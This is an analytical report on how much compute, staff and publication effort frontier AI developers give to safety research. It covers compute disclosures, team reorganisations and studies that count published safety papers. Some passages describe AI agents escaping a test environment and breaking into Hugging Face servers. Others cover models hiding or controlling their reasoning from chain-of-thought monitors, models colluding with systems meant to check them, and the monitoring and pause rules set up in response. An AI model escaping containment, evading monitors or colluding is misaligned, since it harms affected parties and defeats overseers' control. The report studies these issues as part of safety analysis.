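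Staff outside safety were leaving too. Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left OpenAI in 2026 by mid-August. The company also lost its chief revenue officer and Brad Lightcap, a former finance and operating chief, in that period, so a run of departures from safety jobs looks less unusual. The 2024 departures are more telling, because Kokotajlo's estimate covers a whole group of specialists and implies that nearly half left within months.

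### What can a reorganisation prove about resources?

A reorganisation shows who has gained or lost authority, but not how much time or compute the work gets afterwards. It may also remove a public target, as when OpenAI dissolved the team at the centre of its compute pledge.

Suppose a developer moves ten full-time alignment researchers into teams that train commercial models. If they can each spend half the week on their old projects, the company still has the equivalent of five full-time alignment researchers. If they can spend only one day in five, it has the equivalent of two. The announcement and the new organisation chart would be the same in both cases.

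A team can also lose resources without being reorganised. OpenAI was turning down Superalignment's requests for chips while the team still had two prominent leaders and a public promise of compute. Judging by the organisation chart in early 2024, long-term alignment research would have seemed to be doing well.

Even if the dispersed researchers did get fewer resources, their work on safety may not have been the reason. According to TechBriefly, OpenAI also refused or reduced funding for research outside language models, and the teams behind its image and video generators were short of resources. It seems more likely that OpenAI was concentrating on its main product than that it particularly disliked safety research. Chen told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI was still committed to long-term foundational research, and that combining research with real-world use sped up learning.

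OpenAI probably had fewer experienced people working full-time on long-term alignment in late 2024 than a year earlier, because it had closed its Superalignment team and staff had left afterward. Those events are poor evidence about its staffing in 2026, since by then the company had had two years to hire and train replacements.

### Should safety researchers have their own team?

When OpenAI dispersed the Superalignment team, several AI safety experts told The Information that separating it from other research might have been a mistake, partly because separation can set the two groups against each other. People who work on a model every day also have more chances to change it. A central risk team may write warnings that nobody acts on, while the engineers who could fix the problem work elsewhere. Chen's point about coordination is similar, because a separate team has less time to catch up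 with each model if the company trains and releases them faster.

This argument is strongest for alignment training, which researchers cannot do without access to the main training runs. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it was applying its core alignment techniques at more stages of training its most capable models. In September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. A separate team writing papers about future systems would have found it harder to achieve this. However, this is OpenAI's assessment of its own model, and nobody can know what a well-funded separate team would have achieved. Dispersal also did little to increase the influence of the researchers who resigned.

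The argument applies poorly to AGI Readiness, whose job was to advise executives and the board. Being closer to a training run would not have made that advice more influential. Much the same is true of Mission Alignment.

The Superalignment team was separate and OpenAI had publicly promised it compute, yet it received less than promised. Its case therefore only partly supports the objection that dispersing researchers leaves them without a protected budget. Having a separate budget didn't prevent the shortfall, but it let team members see it by comparing what they received with what OpenAI had promised. After OpenAI spread the work across its research organisation, there was no longer an obvious figure to compare.

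The other objection is that dispersed researchers lack independence. Those who assess a model may find it hard to object if they report to the people who need to release it. Critics had a related concern in 2024, when OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee to advise its board and made Altman a member. OpenAI partly addressed that concern in September, when Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor on OpenAI's board, became chair.

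In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an evaluation group that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

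OpenAI did not say exactly what the researchers had shared, so it is hard to judge who was right. The three feared that the company's handling of the case had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly, which could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings. A separate team might not have helped, since Leike ran one and, by his own account, had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time before he resigned. Rules about what staff may tell outside assessors, and about who can fire them for it, would probably protect independent views better than a separate team would.

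Spreading researchers across other teams makes sense if they are trying to change how a model behaves, since they need to work with the people training it, but it is riskier for those who decide whether the model is safe enough. OpenAI therefore had a better case for moving the Superalignment researchers into its research organisation than for leaving Preparedness without a dedicated head.

### Did alignment research at OpenAI stop?

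*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, September 2026) is the best public overview of what became of the Superalignment team's work at OpenAI. It divides alignment into two parts. "Goal alignment" is whether a model tries to do what someone has asked, which matters a great deal for products. "Value alignment" is whether it holds to broad principles in unfamiliar situations, even if it believes that nobody is watching. Pachocki considers value alignment the part with long-term importance, and it is close to what the Superalignment team was working on.

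OpenAI uses two main kinds of training for this, and Pachocki describes a weakness in each. In the first, an AI system grades a model's actions against a written set of principles, and training rewards the model for following them. This works well on average but depends on how many situations the training covers. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents followed their training to avoid tricking people into helping them, but they violated other limits they should have respected.

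The second approach uses what a model has learned from text during pretraining. Researchers can add examples of good behaviour to the data, or steer the model towards the better-behaved characters it has learned to imitate. But if later training pushes the model hard enough towards difficult goals, it may learn to distort its good principles to justify whatever achieves those goals.

Because neither method is reliable, OpenAI also needs ways to check the result. Its main approach has been chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a monitor reads the reasoning that many models write before they answer and looks for signs of trouble. OpenAI rewards the model for the outcome and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there. When OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, it hid the reasoning from users, mainly to avoid pressure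 to make it more presentable, but also to stop rivals from training their own models on it.

Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at controlling their reasoning, and as pretraining improves, they can do more without writing their reasoning down. This last problem is awkward for OpenAI because better pretraining is one of the main ways it makes its models more capable. Pachocki hopes to combine written reasoning with monitors that can inspect a model's internal activity.

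This research would count as long-term alignment research by its purpose, since it concerns systems that people can no longer check unaided. It fits the time-horizon test less clearly because it also helps OpenAI run its current models. Pachocki thinks this overlap is normal. He says progress on alignment has been closely tied to general progress in AI, and gives reinforcement learning from human feedback and chain-of-thought monitoring as examples. This view suits a company that wants to keep training larger models, but both examples support it.

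OpenAI has kept something like the Superalignment team's plan to build an automated alignment researcher. Pachocki lists an automated AI researcher as part of the company's first priority and says OpenAI will work with it on alignment. Altman's target for a fully automated researcher is March 2028. The new plan is broader than the Superalignment team's because an automated AI researcher can also make models more capable. OpenAI would have to decide how much of the automated researcher's time to spend on alignment, and Pachocki gives no figure for that. He says the company invests heavily in alignment research, but he doesn't say how many people or chips it uses.

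### The August 2026 pause

The Hugging Face break-in also led OpenAI to slow its training. On 20 July, it shut down a service that its training runs used to execute code, and later restored it with restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 7 August, it decided that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, and began moving work on the model to more secure systems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model's development specifically because of cyber risks.

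OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained the changes on 18 August. The company was still holding off on its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller runs, tested its safeguards and looked for stronger evidence that its models were aligned. It had also expanded its monitoring. Simple detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If those find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

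These events partly test whether dispersing safety work across teams is effective. Preparedness lost its leader in July, yet OpenAI still acted on the team's framework in August, on preliminary evidence and despite considerable disruption to its research. The 30-minute rule also gives staff from several teams clear grounds to stop a run. However, OpenAI had just suffered a very public security failure, which would have made caution easier to defend inside the company. A warning that arrives when nothing has gone wrong will be a harder test. OpenAI also had not said who made the August decision, so it is unclear how much influence the safety staff had over it.

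The pause freed little compute. In the week after 7 August, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. That rise offset about 85% of the fall. If Astra-class models started with 100 units of compute, they lost 59.2 units and other models gained about 50. Since those 50 units were a 17.2% increase, other models must have started with about 290. The total therefore fell by roughly 9 units out of 390, or a little over 2%.

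Some of the compute that moved may have gone to alignment research. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first, so that work probably restarted sooner than the rest. But the published figures break down compute by type of model rather than purpose, so they cannot show whether alignment research received a larger share. The new monitoring uses about 20% of the inference compute being monitored, but it checks models that OpenAI is already training and testing.

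OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, less than four weeks after deciding that the model's cyber capabilities might be critical. Fortune (2026) reported that it was the first model the company had rated at that level.

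## How much computing power and money goes to safety work now?

In September 2026 Anthropic published a breakdown of compute by purpose, which OpenAI's August figures had lacked. Anthropic estimated that safety work had used about 6% of its R&D compute between 13 and 20 July, EconoTimes reported. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) do not appear to have published an equivalent figure, so Anthropic's own estimate for that one week is the best public evidence of how developers currently divide compute.

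Anthropic released the figure on 17 September, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to slow down together. According to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), the company measures compute because its allocation shows where a developer is concentrating its efforts, and because compute is easier to verify than most other inputs to AI research, which could make it useful in a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic discussed reserving resources for safety as an example of what developers could do. The 6% describes what it did in July and is not a target.

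### What did Anthropic count as safety?

According to IT之家, Anthropic called its estimate conservative because the figure excludes any work that improves both safety and capabilities. The estimate also excludes the compute used to run Anthropic's safety classifiers.

The rule on mixed work could change the safety share substantially. Under it, OpenAI's InstructGPT project would not have counted as safety work, and Anthropic's own reinforcement learning stage probably would not either. If a tenth of the other 94% of R&D compute went to mixed work, and half of that deserved to count as safety, the safety share would be 10.7% rather than 6%. Those proportions are invented, and nobody outside Anthropic knows the real ones. The strict rule stops a developer from raising its safety share by relabelling ordinary training runs, but it undercounts the safety work of a company that builds its best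 alignment research into the training of its products.

The 6% excludes the classifiers, which are a large part of product safety, so it mainly covers research. That research may include catastrophic-risk evaluations of the next release as well as long-term alignment work.

It is also unclear how Anthropic classified the compute it uses to monitor its own AI agents. One system checks agents' actions in advance and blocks dangerous ones. It covered more than a billion decisions in August 2026. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer review, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead suggests that such systems use a lot of compute, so whether they are included could considerably change the share counted as safety work.

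Measuring safety compute also requires deciding which jobs count as safety research. In the same release, Anthropic separately measured how much of its research AI now does, and it used its own model, Claude, for most of the sorting. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and grouped them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then studied how people and AI systems did each task, and a separate Claude model judged how far AI had automated it. It is unclear from news reports whether Anthropic sorted its compute the same way. If it did, an AI model decided which jobs were safety research, and an auditor would want to check a sample of them by hand.

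The news reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. According to IT之家, safety research took about 12% of the compute used for AI-driven R&D. According to EconoTimes, AI-driven R&D used about 12% of all R&D compute, so the figure would not show safety's share. IT之家's version fits Anthropic's remark that safety research needs less compute than frontier training, because leaving out the largest training runs would raise safety's share. EconoTimes' version is also plausible, since Anthropic had discussed limiting how much compute AI research agents can use. The reports agree on the 6% figure, so that number is safer to use.

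### How much can one week show?

The share of a developer's R&D compute that goes to safety can change a lot from week to week, even if its safety researchers use the same amount. Suppose R&D uses 100 units of compute, six of them for safety. If a training run that used 40 units ends and the company switches those chips to serving customers, safety's share rises to 10% (6 out of 60). If the company instead starts a new training run on 50 units that had been serving customers, the share falls to 4% (6 out of 150). Quarterly or annual averages would smooth out most of this variation.

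Anthropic chose the week and calculated the figure itself. There is no sign that it picked a favourable week, and both of its exclusions lowered the safety figure. It presents the measurements as prototypes and accepts that comparing developers would require common methods and independent checks. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor metrics like this one and could establish whether 6% was typical.

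Counting chip-hours can also mislead if safety researchers get older chips, as one safety researcher said happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team. A team with 6% of the chip-hours, on chips half as fast as everyone else's, would have about 3% of the computing power. Dean and Larsen would therefore convert all chips to a common unit, such as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s.

Even a perfect compute figure would not capture work that needs few chips. Westover and Sheffield ignore such work in their classification because they want to limit capability research, and research that uses little compute hardly affects the total. That makes sense for setting a cap, but it is a poor way to judge a company's effort on safety.

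### From R&D compute to all compute

Converting the 6% into a share of all compute requires knowing how much of the total goes to R&D. Dean and Larsen's November 2026 proposal includes an example of what a developer might disclose, and a second version in which the developer has deliberately slowed its capability research.

| Use of compute | Example without a slowdown | Example with a slowdown |
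|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

*Illustrative figures. The columns fall just short of 100% because the charts separately mark a small amount of customer use that the company later trains on.*

In the first version, R&D uses 64% + 4% = 68% of all compute. If Anthropic divided its chips the same way, its safety research would use 6% × 68%, or about 4% of the total. That share would be 3% if R&D used half of all compute, and 4.8% if it used 80%.

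The 68% is an assumption. Dean and Larsen offer the chart as an example of what a disclosure would look like and cite no source for it. In their announcement of the proposal, they say they are not very confident in any given detail. Their 4% for non-capabilities R&D is 5.9% of the R&D total, so they may have built the example around Anthropic's figure. If they did, the agreement between the two numbers is not independent evidence that Anthropic's estimate was right.

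Their 4% for safeguards needs the same caution, because it is an example and no developer has confirmed anything like it. It would mean that a developer spends as much compute on filtering customers' conversations as on all its research that does not advance capabilities. Product safety would then take at least half of all safety compute, and more if some of the non-capabilities R&D is not safety research. Westover and Sheffield, for instance, would also let some narrow product development count as non-capabilities work.

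As the second column shows, a share of R&D can easily exaggerate a change. Non-capabilities research grows from 4% to 11% of all compute, less than a threefold rise. As a share of R&D it grows from 6% to 37%, mostly because capability research has shrunk. A developer could double its reported share without giving safety researchers any more compute. If it cut capability research from 64% of total compute to 30% and moved the difference to serving customers, the same 4% for safety would become nearly 12% of R&D.

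That would still be a real change, and possibly a good one, since it would slow capability research relative to safety. But it would not allow any more safety experiments. A developer that wants people to understand its safety effort should publish safety's share of R&D, its share of all compute, and the amount of compute it uses.

### Is 6% less generous than OpenAI's 20%?

OpenAI's 2023 pledge isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 6%, although its percentage is more than three times as large. OpenAI promised to devote a fraction of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to four years of work on aligning superintelligence. Anthropic's figure is the share of its R&D compute that went to all its safety-only research during one week of 2026.

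Expressing both figures as shares of total compute can reverse the comparison. On the illustrative split above, Anthropic's safety research used about 4% of its total compute. If OpenAI had provided 20% of the July 2023 amount every year while its capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, the pledge would now equal only about 1.3% of its total, roughly a third of Anthropic's share. But if OpenAI had promised a fifth of all its compute, as many people believed, its share would be nearly five times Anthropic's. The growth rate and the R&D split are both assumptions, so the exact ratios mean little, but the range is so wide that comparing "6%" with "20%" directly is useless.

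The *New Yorker* reported that the Superalignment team received 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute. Although this is a share of the total, it covers only one team in 2023 and 2024, so these figures don't show that Anthropic now gives safety two to four times as large a share as OpenAI does.

### What other developers leave out

When a developer doesn't publish the share of its compute it uses for safety, outsiders must first estimate its total compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes such estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Each estimate is a single total covering research, training and customer use.

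Those totals would be much more informative if the companies also published the share that goes to safety. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If OpenAI gave 4% of that to safety research, the researchers would have had 0.4% to 0.6% of the world's supply, enough for a very large research programme despite being a small part of OpenAI's total. If it gave 0.5%, they would have had an eighth as much. The public can't tell which share is closer to the truth.

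In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls for companies to report regularly how much compute they use for AI R&D, safety R&D and serving customers, and for outside auditors to check the reports. Developers have some legitimate reasons to resist, since a detailed breakdown could show rivals when a large training run is under way. Reporting the share of compute used for safety, averaged over a quarter, would reveal much less.

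### Do company accounts show safety spending?

Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and in October 2026 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This legally allows its directors to spend money on safety that does not pay for itself, but it does not set an amount.

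Investors may not learn the amount from the accounts, either. US accounting rules require a company to disclose its total R&D expense, but not to divide it by purpose. That total can include the salaries of both alignment and capability researchers. The cost of the chips that run safeguards for paying customers would more naturally belong under the cost of providing the service, and the pay of staff who handle abuse reports might appear there or under general operating expenses. A company could choose to add up its safety spending from all these categories and publish the total.

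Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing closely and listed ten main takeaways, none of which gives a safety budget. He thought Anthropic had played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal company. The filing's tone may reflect its audience more than Anthropic's safety budget, because a share prospectus is a place to reassure investors that safety will not reduce profits. In September, by contrast, Anthropic was trying to persuade the public that developers should slow down.

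The filing does suggest that Anthropic's safety research is not limited by cash. Mowshowitz calculated that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its commitments to buy compute came to roughly $800 billion, and he expected it to need more. If Anthropic gave safety research 4% of that compute, as in the illustrative calculation above, the share would be worth about $32 billion over the life of the contracts, though the company has not promised this. At that scale, an extra percentage point of compute is likely to matter far more than a few dozen extra salaries.

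Some of the cost of safety is lost revenue, which is not recorded as safety spending. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply from Amodei to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had criticised Anthropic. Amodei listed decisions that he said had cost the company a lot commercially, such as delaying its Mythos model, filtering biology questions very aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that these decisions had been costly, though he thought other considerations had forced several of them. Calvin had pointed to Anthropic's heavy use of internal compute to speed up AI research, which Amodei regarded as ordinary business.

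Less is on record about OpenAI's finances. Its audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron's reporting, which the *Financial Times* verified, rather than through a securities filing. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that they show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Nearly half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute.

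Those payments show why financial accounts are a poor place to look for the split. A bill for chips is the same whether the chips were training a better coding model or testing one for deception. Only a developer's internal records of who ran which job can separate the two, and Anthropic must have used such records for its July estimate. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) would be a natural place to repeat that estimate every year, since the report is due to appear annually and its first heading is solving the technical problems of AI safety. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, also writes in the foreword that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith.

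### Grants to outside researchers

Developers can also fund alignment research outside the company. This money is easier to trace than internal spending because companies usually announce their grants. OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, run with Eric Schmidt, offered $10 million in total, about as much as OpenAI paid Microsoft every five hours, on average, in 2025. That is about 0.03% of OpenAI's costs that year. R&D spending alone would be a fairer comparison, but even if it made up only half of those costs, the grants would equal less than 0.1% of it.

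The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because it launched the grants in late 2023, when it was spending much less. Small grants can also achieve a lot, since a graduate student working on theory or small models may need very little compute. But grants are a weak substitute for internal research on the newest systems, because they cannot pay for much time on frontier hardware, and outside researchers seldom have full access to an unreleased model.

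Anthropic may soon give away much more. Amodei's list of costly decisions included a recent 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund. If that means 5% of the whole company, every $100 billion of Anthropic's value would put $5 billion into the fund, 500 times the value of OpenAI's Fast Grants. But "public benefit" covers far more than alignment, and Anthropic's public benefit report also has headings for democracy, prosperity and sharing the gains from AI. If 1% of the fund went to alignment researchers, they would get $50 million for every $100 billion of the company's value, five times what the Fast Grants offered.

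## What does the research that developers publish show about their priorities?

Most developers don't disclose how much compute they use for safety, so outsiders have tried to infer their priorities by counting the papers they publish. The results of two such studies seem to conflict. One suggests that developers publish most in the areas of safety research that also help their business. The other found that they concentrate on alignment and publish little about the harm their products might do once people are using them.

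### Which safety research did developers publish from 2022 to 2024?

Delaney and colleagues counted papers about developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse. They covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They looked through the companies' websites and searched an online archive for papers with certain keywords in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They then read the titles and abstracts of the 80 papers they found and put each paper in the category that fitted best.

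Because some research is never published, they also asked what the companies stood to gain from each kind of research. They considered three incentives. Research can improve a company's reputation, which helps it attract customers and staff. It can also help the company satisfy regulators, or make its models more useful, as RLHF did. They left out the values of the companies' leaders and employees, partly because they expected profit to matter more as the financial stakes grew.

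| Field | Papers | What a company gains or risks | Expected trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 (39%) | More helpful, less offensive chatbots | Stays large |
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | Attracts technical staff; product gains are indirect | Stays large |
| Robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 (13%) | Fewer embarrassing failures; sales in higher-stakes settings | Stays large |
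| Safety evaluations | 9 (11%) | Reassures the public and regulators | Stays large |
| Power-seeking | 3 (4%) | Little now; the remedies could make AI agents less useful | Some growth |
| Honesty | 3 (4%) | More reliable answers | Some growth |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 (3%) | Helps with privacy law | Some growth |
| Safety by design | 2 (3%) | Little; safer designs may be less capable | Neglect |
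| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 (1%) | Bad publicity, new regulation, legal liability | Neglect |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Useful as agents spread, but blame for failures is unclear | Neglect |
| Control (limiting the damage a misaligned model can do) | 0 | Little publicity or product value | Some growth |

The companies have different reasons to avoid the three fields marked "neglect". A model organism is a fairly simple AI system that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, so that they can study it, much as biologists study mice. Customers gain nothing from this research, and journalists may find it alarming. It also creates evidence that the company knew how its products could be unsafe, which could make a court more likely to find the company negligent after an accident.

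Multi-agent safety covers failures that arise when AI systems interact, such as one system colluding with another it is supposed to check. It can be hard to tell which developer is to blame for such a failure, so each has less reason to prevent it. Research on safety by design explores alternatives to today's methods, such as systems that come with a mathematical proof of safety. Developing these alternatives could take many years, and the resulting systems might be less capable than competing ones.

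Interpretability fits this commercial account less well. It made up almost a quarter of the papers, although few customers would notice progress in it. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues thought its history and values might explain them better than incentives common to all three companies.

The largest category, "human feedback" (39%), is the least informative about long-term research. It combines RLHF, which is product development, with the Superalignment team's work on weak models supervising strong ones, which is research on superhuman systems. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour the techniques that were ready to use, because these would bring benefits sooner and more reliably.

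### Do developers neglect the harm their products do?

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) gathered a much larger collection of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at six American universities and five companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety or reliability, then sorted these into eight categories. In most of their figures, they divided the credit for a paper among its authors' institutions, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

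The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and testing and evaluation. Universities produced most of the research on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues searched for terms connected with high-stakes uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 67 company papers (4%) matched. They found four papers on moderation and filtering in the whole database.

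The 4% figure is a share of all 1,527 company papers on generative AI, including those on capabilities, so it is lower than the share of safety research alone would be. Only 255 of the papers were about safety or reliability. Strauss and colleagues also report what fraction of the papers on each topic counted as safety research, though not separately for companies. If the same fractions apply to companies, about 32 of the 255 papers, or an eighth, dealt with these topics. The universities' share of all generative AI papers was only slightly higher than the companies', at 6%.

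The differences between topics are more informative than the total. The table shows how many papers companies and universities published on each topic per 1,000 of their generative AI papers.

| Topic | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including made-up answers and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation, including spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
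| Disclosure and auditing | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive features | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

*Calculated from Strauss and colleagues' counts.*

Companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did, but about misinformation only a third as often. Customers quickly notice if an assistant makes up answers, while misinformation often harms people who never used the product. The numbers are small (24 company papers on accuracy and eight on misinformation), but they suggest that developers publish more about failures that bother their customers than about harm to others.

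### Is alignment research at odds with product safety?

The companies published a lot about alignment and little about products in use, which seems odd if business pressure favours product safety. This is partly because Strauss and colleagues count post-training, including OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, as alignment research. Post-training turns a model that merely predicts text into an assistant, and they describe its aim as making systems "functional, helpful, and harmless". A large number of alignment papers can therefore mean that a company is working hard on its next product.

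Strauss and colleagues' testing category has a similar problem, because it includes ordinary performance benchmarks. They mainly study whether research deals with a model in the laboratory or a product in use, which is different from whether it serves current products or more capable future systems. For example, a developer that trains a chatbot to respond better to suicidal users is doing product safety, even if it finishes the work before launch.

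Papers also show little about trust and safety work or safeguards, partly because publishing the details of a filter could help people get round it. Four papers on moderation are therefore weak evidence that companies put little effort into it, especially since some companies run classifiers on a huge number of conversations. Delaney and colleagues also could not have found much of this work, because they excluded research on reducing the risks of systems already in use.

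The two studies are therefore compatible. Developers seem to publish a lot of research that makes their models both safer and more useful, and less research on harm to outsiders or on remote dangers. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial pressure, but they think concern about existential risk has also led companies to study the model itself at the expense of its effects on users. The large number of interpretability papers gives this view some support, since commercial incentives alone don't explain them well.

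### How well do paper counts measure resources?

Finke's *How much of AI labs' research is safety* tried to estimate safety's share of research from 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, running up to 2025. Finke used a language model to pick out the safety work by title. By this measure, safety's share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. A commenter pointed out that Finke had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which could account for some of the fall. The biggest problem with estimating the share from publications, raised by another commenter, is that companies publish little of their work on making frontier models more capable, so nobody outside can calculate what fraction of their work is on safety.

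A company's publication policy can change safety's share of its papers even if its staffing stays the same. Suppose a company has 10 safety researchers, who publish one paper each, and 90 capability researchers, who publish nine papers between them. Safety has 10% of the researchers but 53% of the papers. If the company then lets its capability researchers publish twice as much, safety's share of the papers falls to 36%. Google DeepMind may have done something like the reverse. Strauss and colleagues found that its publications on generative AI fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and cite reporting that it may be holding papers back for competitive reasons.

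Even within safety research, some teams publish far more per person than others. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff across the industry work on what it calls iterative alignment, which is mostly post-training. It lists 18 outputs from that work and another 18 from unlearning, where it estimates that 10 to 50 people work. These are rough estimates, the lists are incomplete, and many of the outputs come from outside the leading developers. Still, the two fields would look equal in a simple count of outputs, even though one may have at least ten times as many people.

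Strauss and colleagues argue that companies avoid publishing evidence of bias or manipulation because it could be used against them in court. They note nearly 30 copyright lawsuits against AI developers, but found only about two company papers on copyright. A company could be studying these problems intensively without publishing the results, in which case paper counts would understate its work on product harms. Paper counts would also understate work on model organisms if liability discouraged researchers from publishing it.

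Small decisions about how to search for papers also have large effects. The first version of Delaney and colleagues' study included 61 papers, and correcting an error in the code raised that to 80. A forum commenter familiar with Google DeepMind's interpretability research said that the study missed about half of it. The researchers replied that the missing papers had neither the right keywords in their titles nor a link from the company's website. They counted some of Anthropic's short interpretability updates because Anthropic labeled them papers on its website. Delaney and colleagues also acknowledged that they found no papers on multi-agent safety partly because of how they searched. Google DeepMind had built Melting Pot, a set of tests for how well AI agents cooperate, but the paper's title contained none of the search terms.

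Strauss and colleagues searched for high-stakes topics using terms that included "addictive" and "persuasive", but none about suicide or self-harm. Their search could therefore miss a paper on a self-harm classifier.

Language models make it practical to sort thousands of papers, but they also introduce errors. When Strauss and colleagues asked two models what proportion of the testing papers dealt with products in use, the answers ranged from 15% to 35%, and both models left many papers unclassified. A group listed in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* complained that its entry linked to three real pieces of work but gave them nonexistent titles, which the group suspected a language model had made up.

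There is also no agreed definition of safety for a model to apply. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted 6,442 papers by their keywords and found that 45% were only about safety, 46% only about ethics and 9% about both. Counting ethics as part of safety can therefore nearly double a study's total. Strauss and colleagues include ethics, while Delaney and colleagues mostly leave it out.

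Counting citations gives more weight to influential papers, but it can reverse the result of counting papers. In Strauss and colleagues' data, universities produced more papers on medicine than companies did (53 against nine), but the companies' papers had more citations (1,239 against 880). Leaving out a single paper can also change a citation total substantially. The data omitted the main InstructGPT paper, whose roughly 13,000 citations would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by nearly three-quarters.

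Citations also measure a paper's influence rather than the money spent on it, since a cheap experiment may be widely cited and an expensive one may fail and never be published. Zach Stein-Perlman, who compiled *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, planned to have safety researchers score each paper for quality but gave up, mainly for lack of willing scorers. Stein-Perlman also thought a small company deserved more credit than a large one for the same output, but found company size too hard to measure.

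Paper counts are poor evidence of how much a developer spends on safety. They are better evidence of which topics its researchers work on, provided the topics are about equally easy to publish. For example, a lack of interpretability papers would be a much stronger sign that a developer neglects the topic than a lack of papers on filters, because there is little reason to keep interpretability research secret.

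### How has the published research changed since 2024?

Both datasets are now old. The most recent comparison of developers is in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The index extends Stein-Perlman's list to the end of May 2026, counting technical research that could plausibly help prevent extreme harm from misalignment or misuse.

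| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

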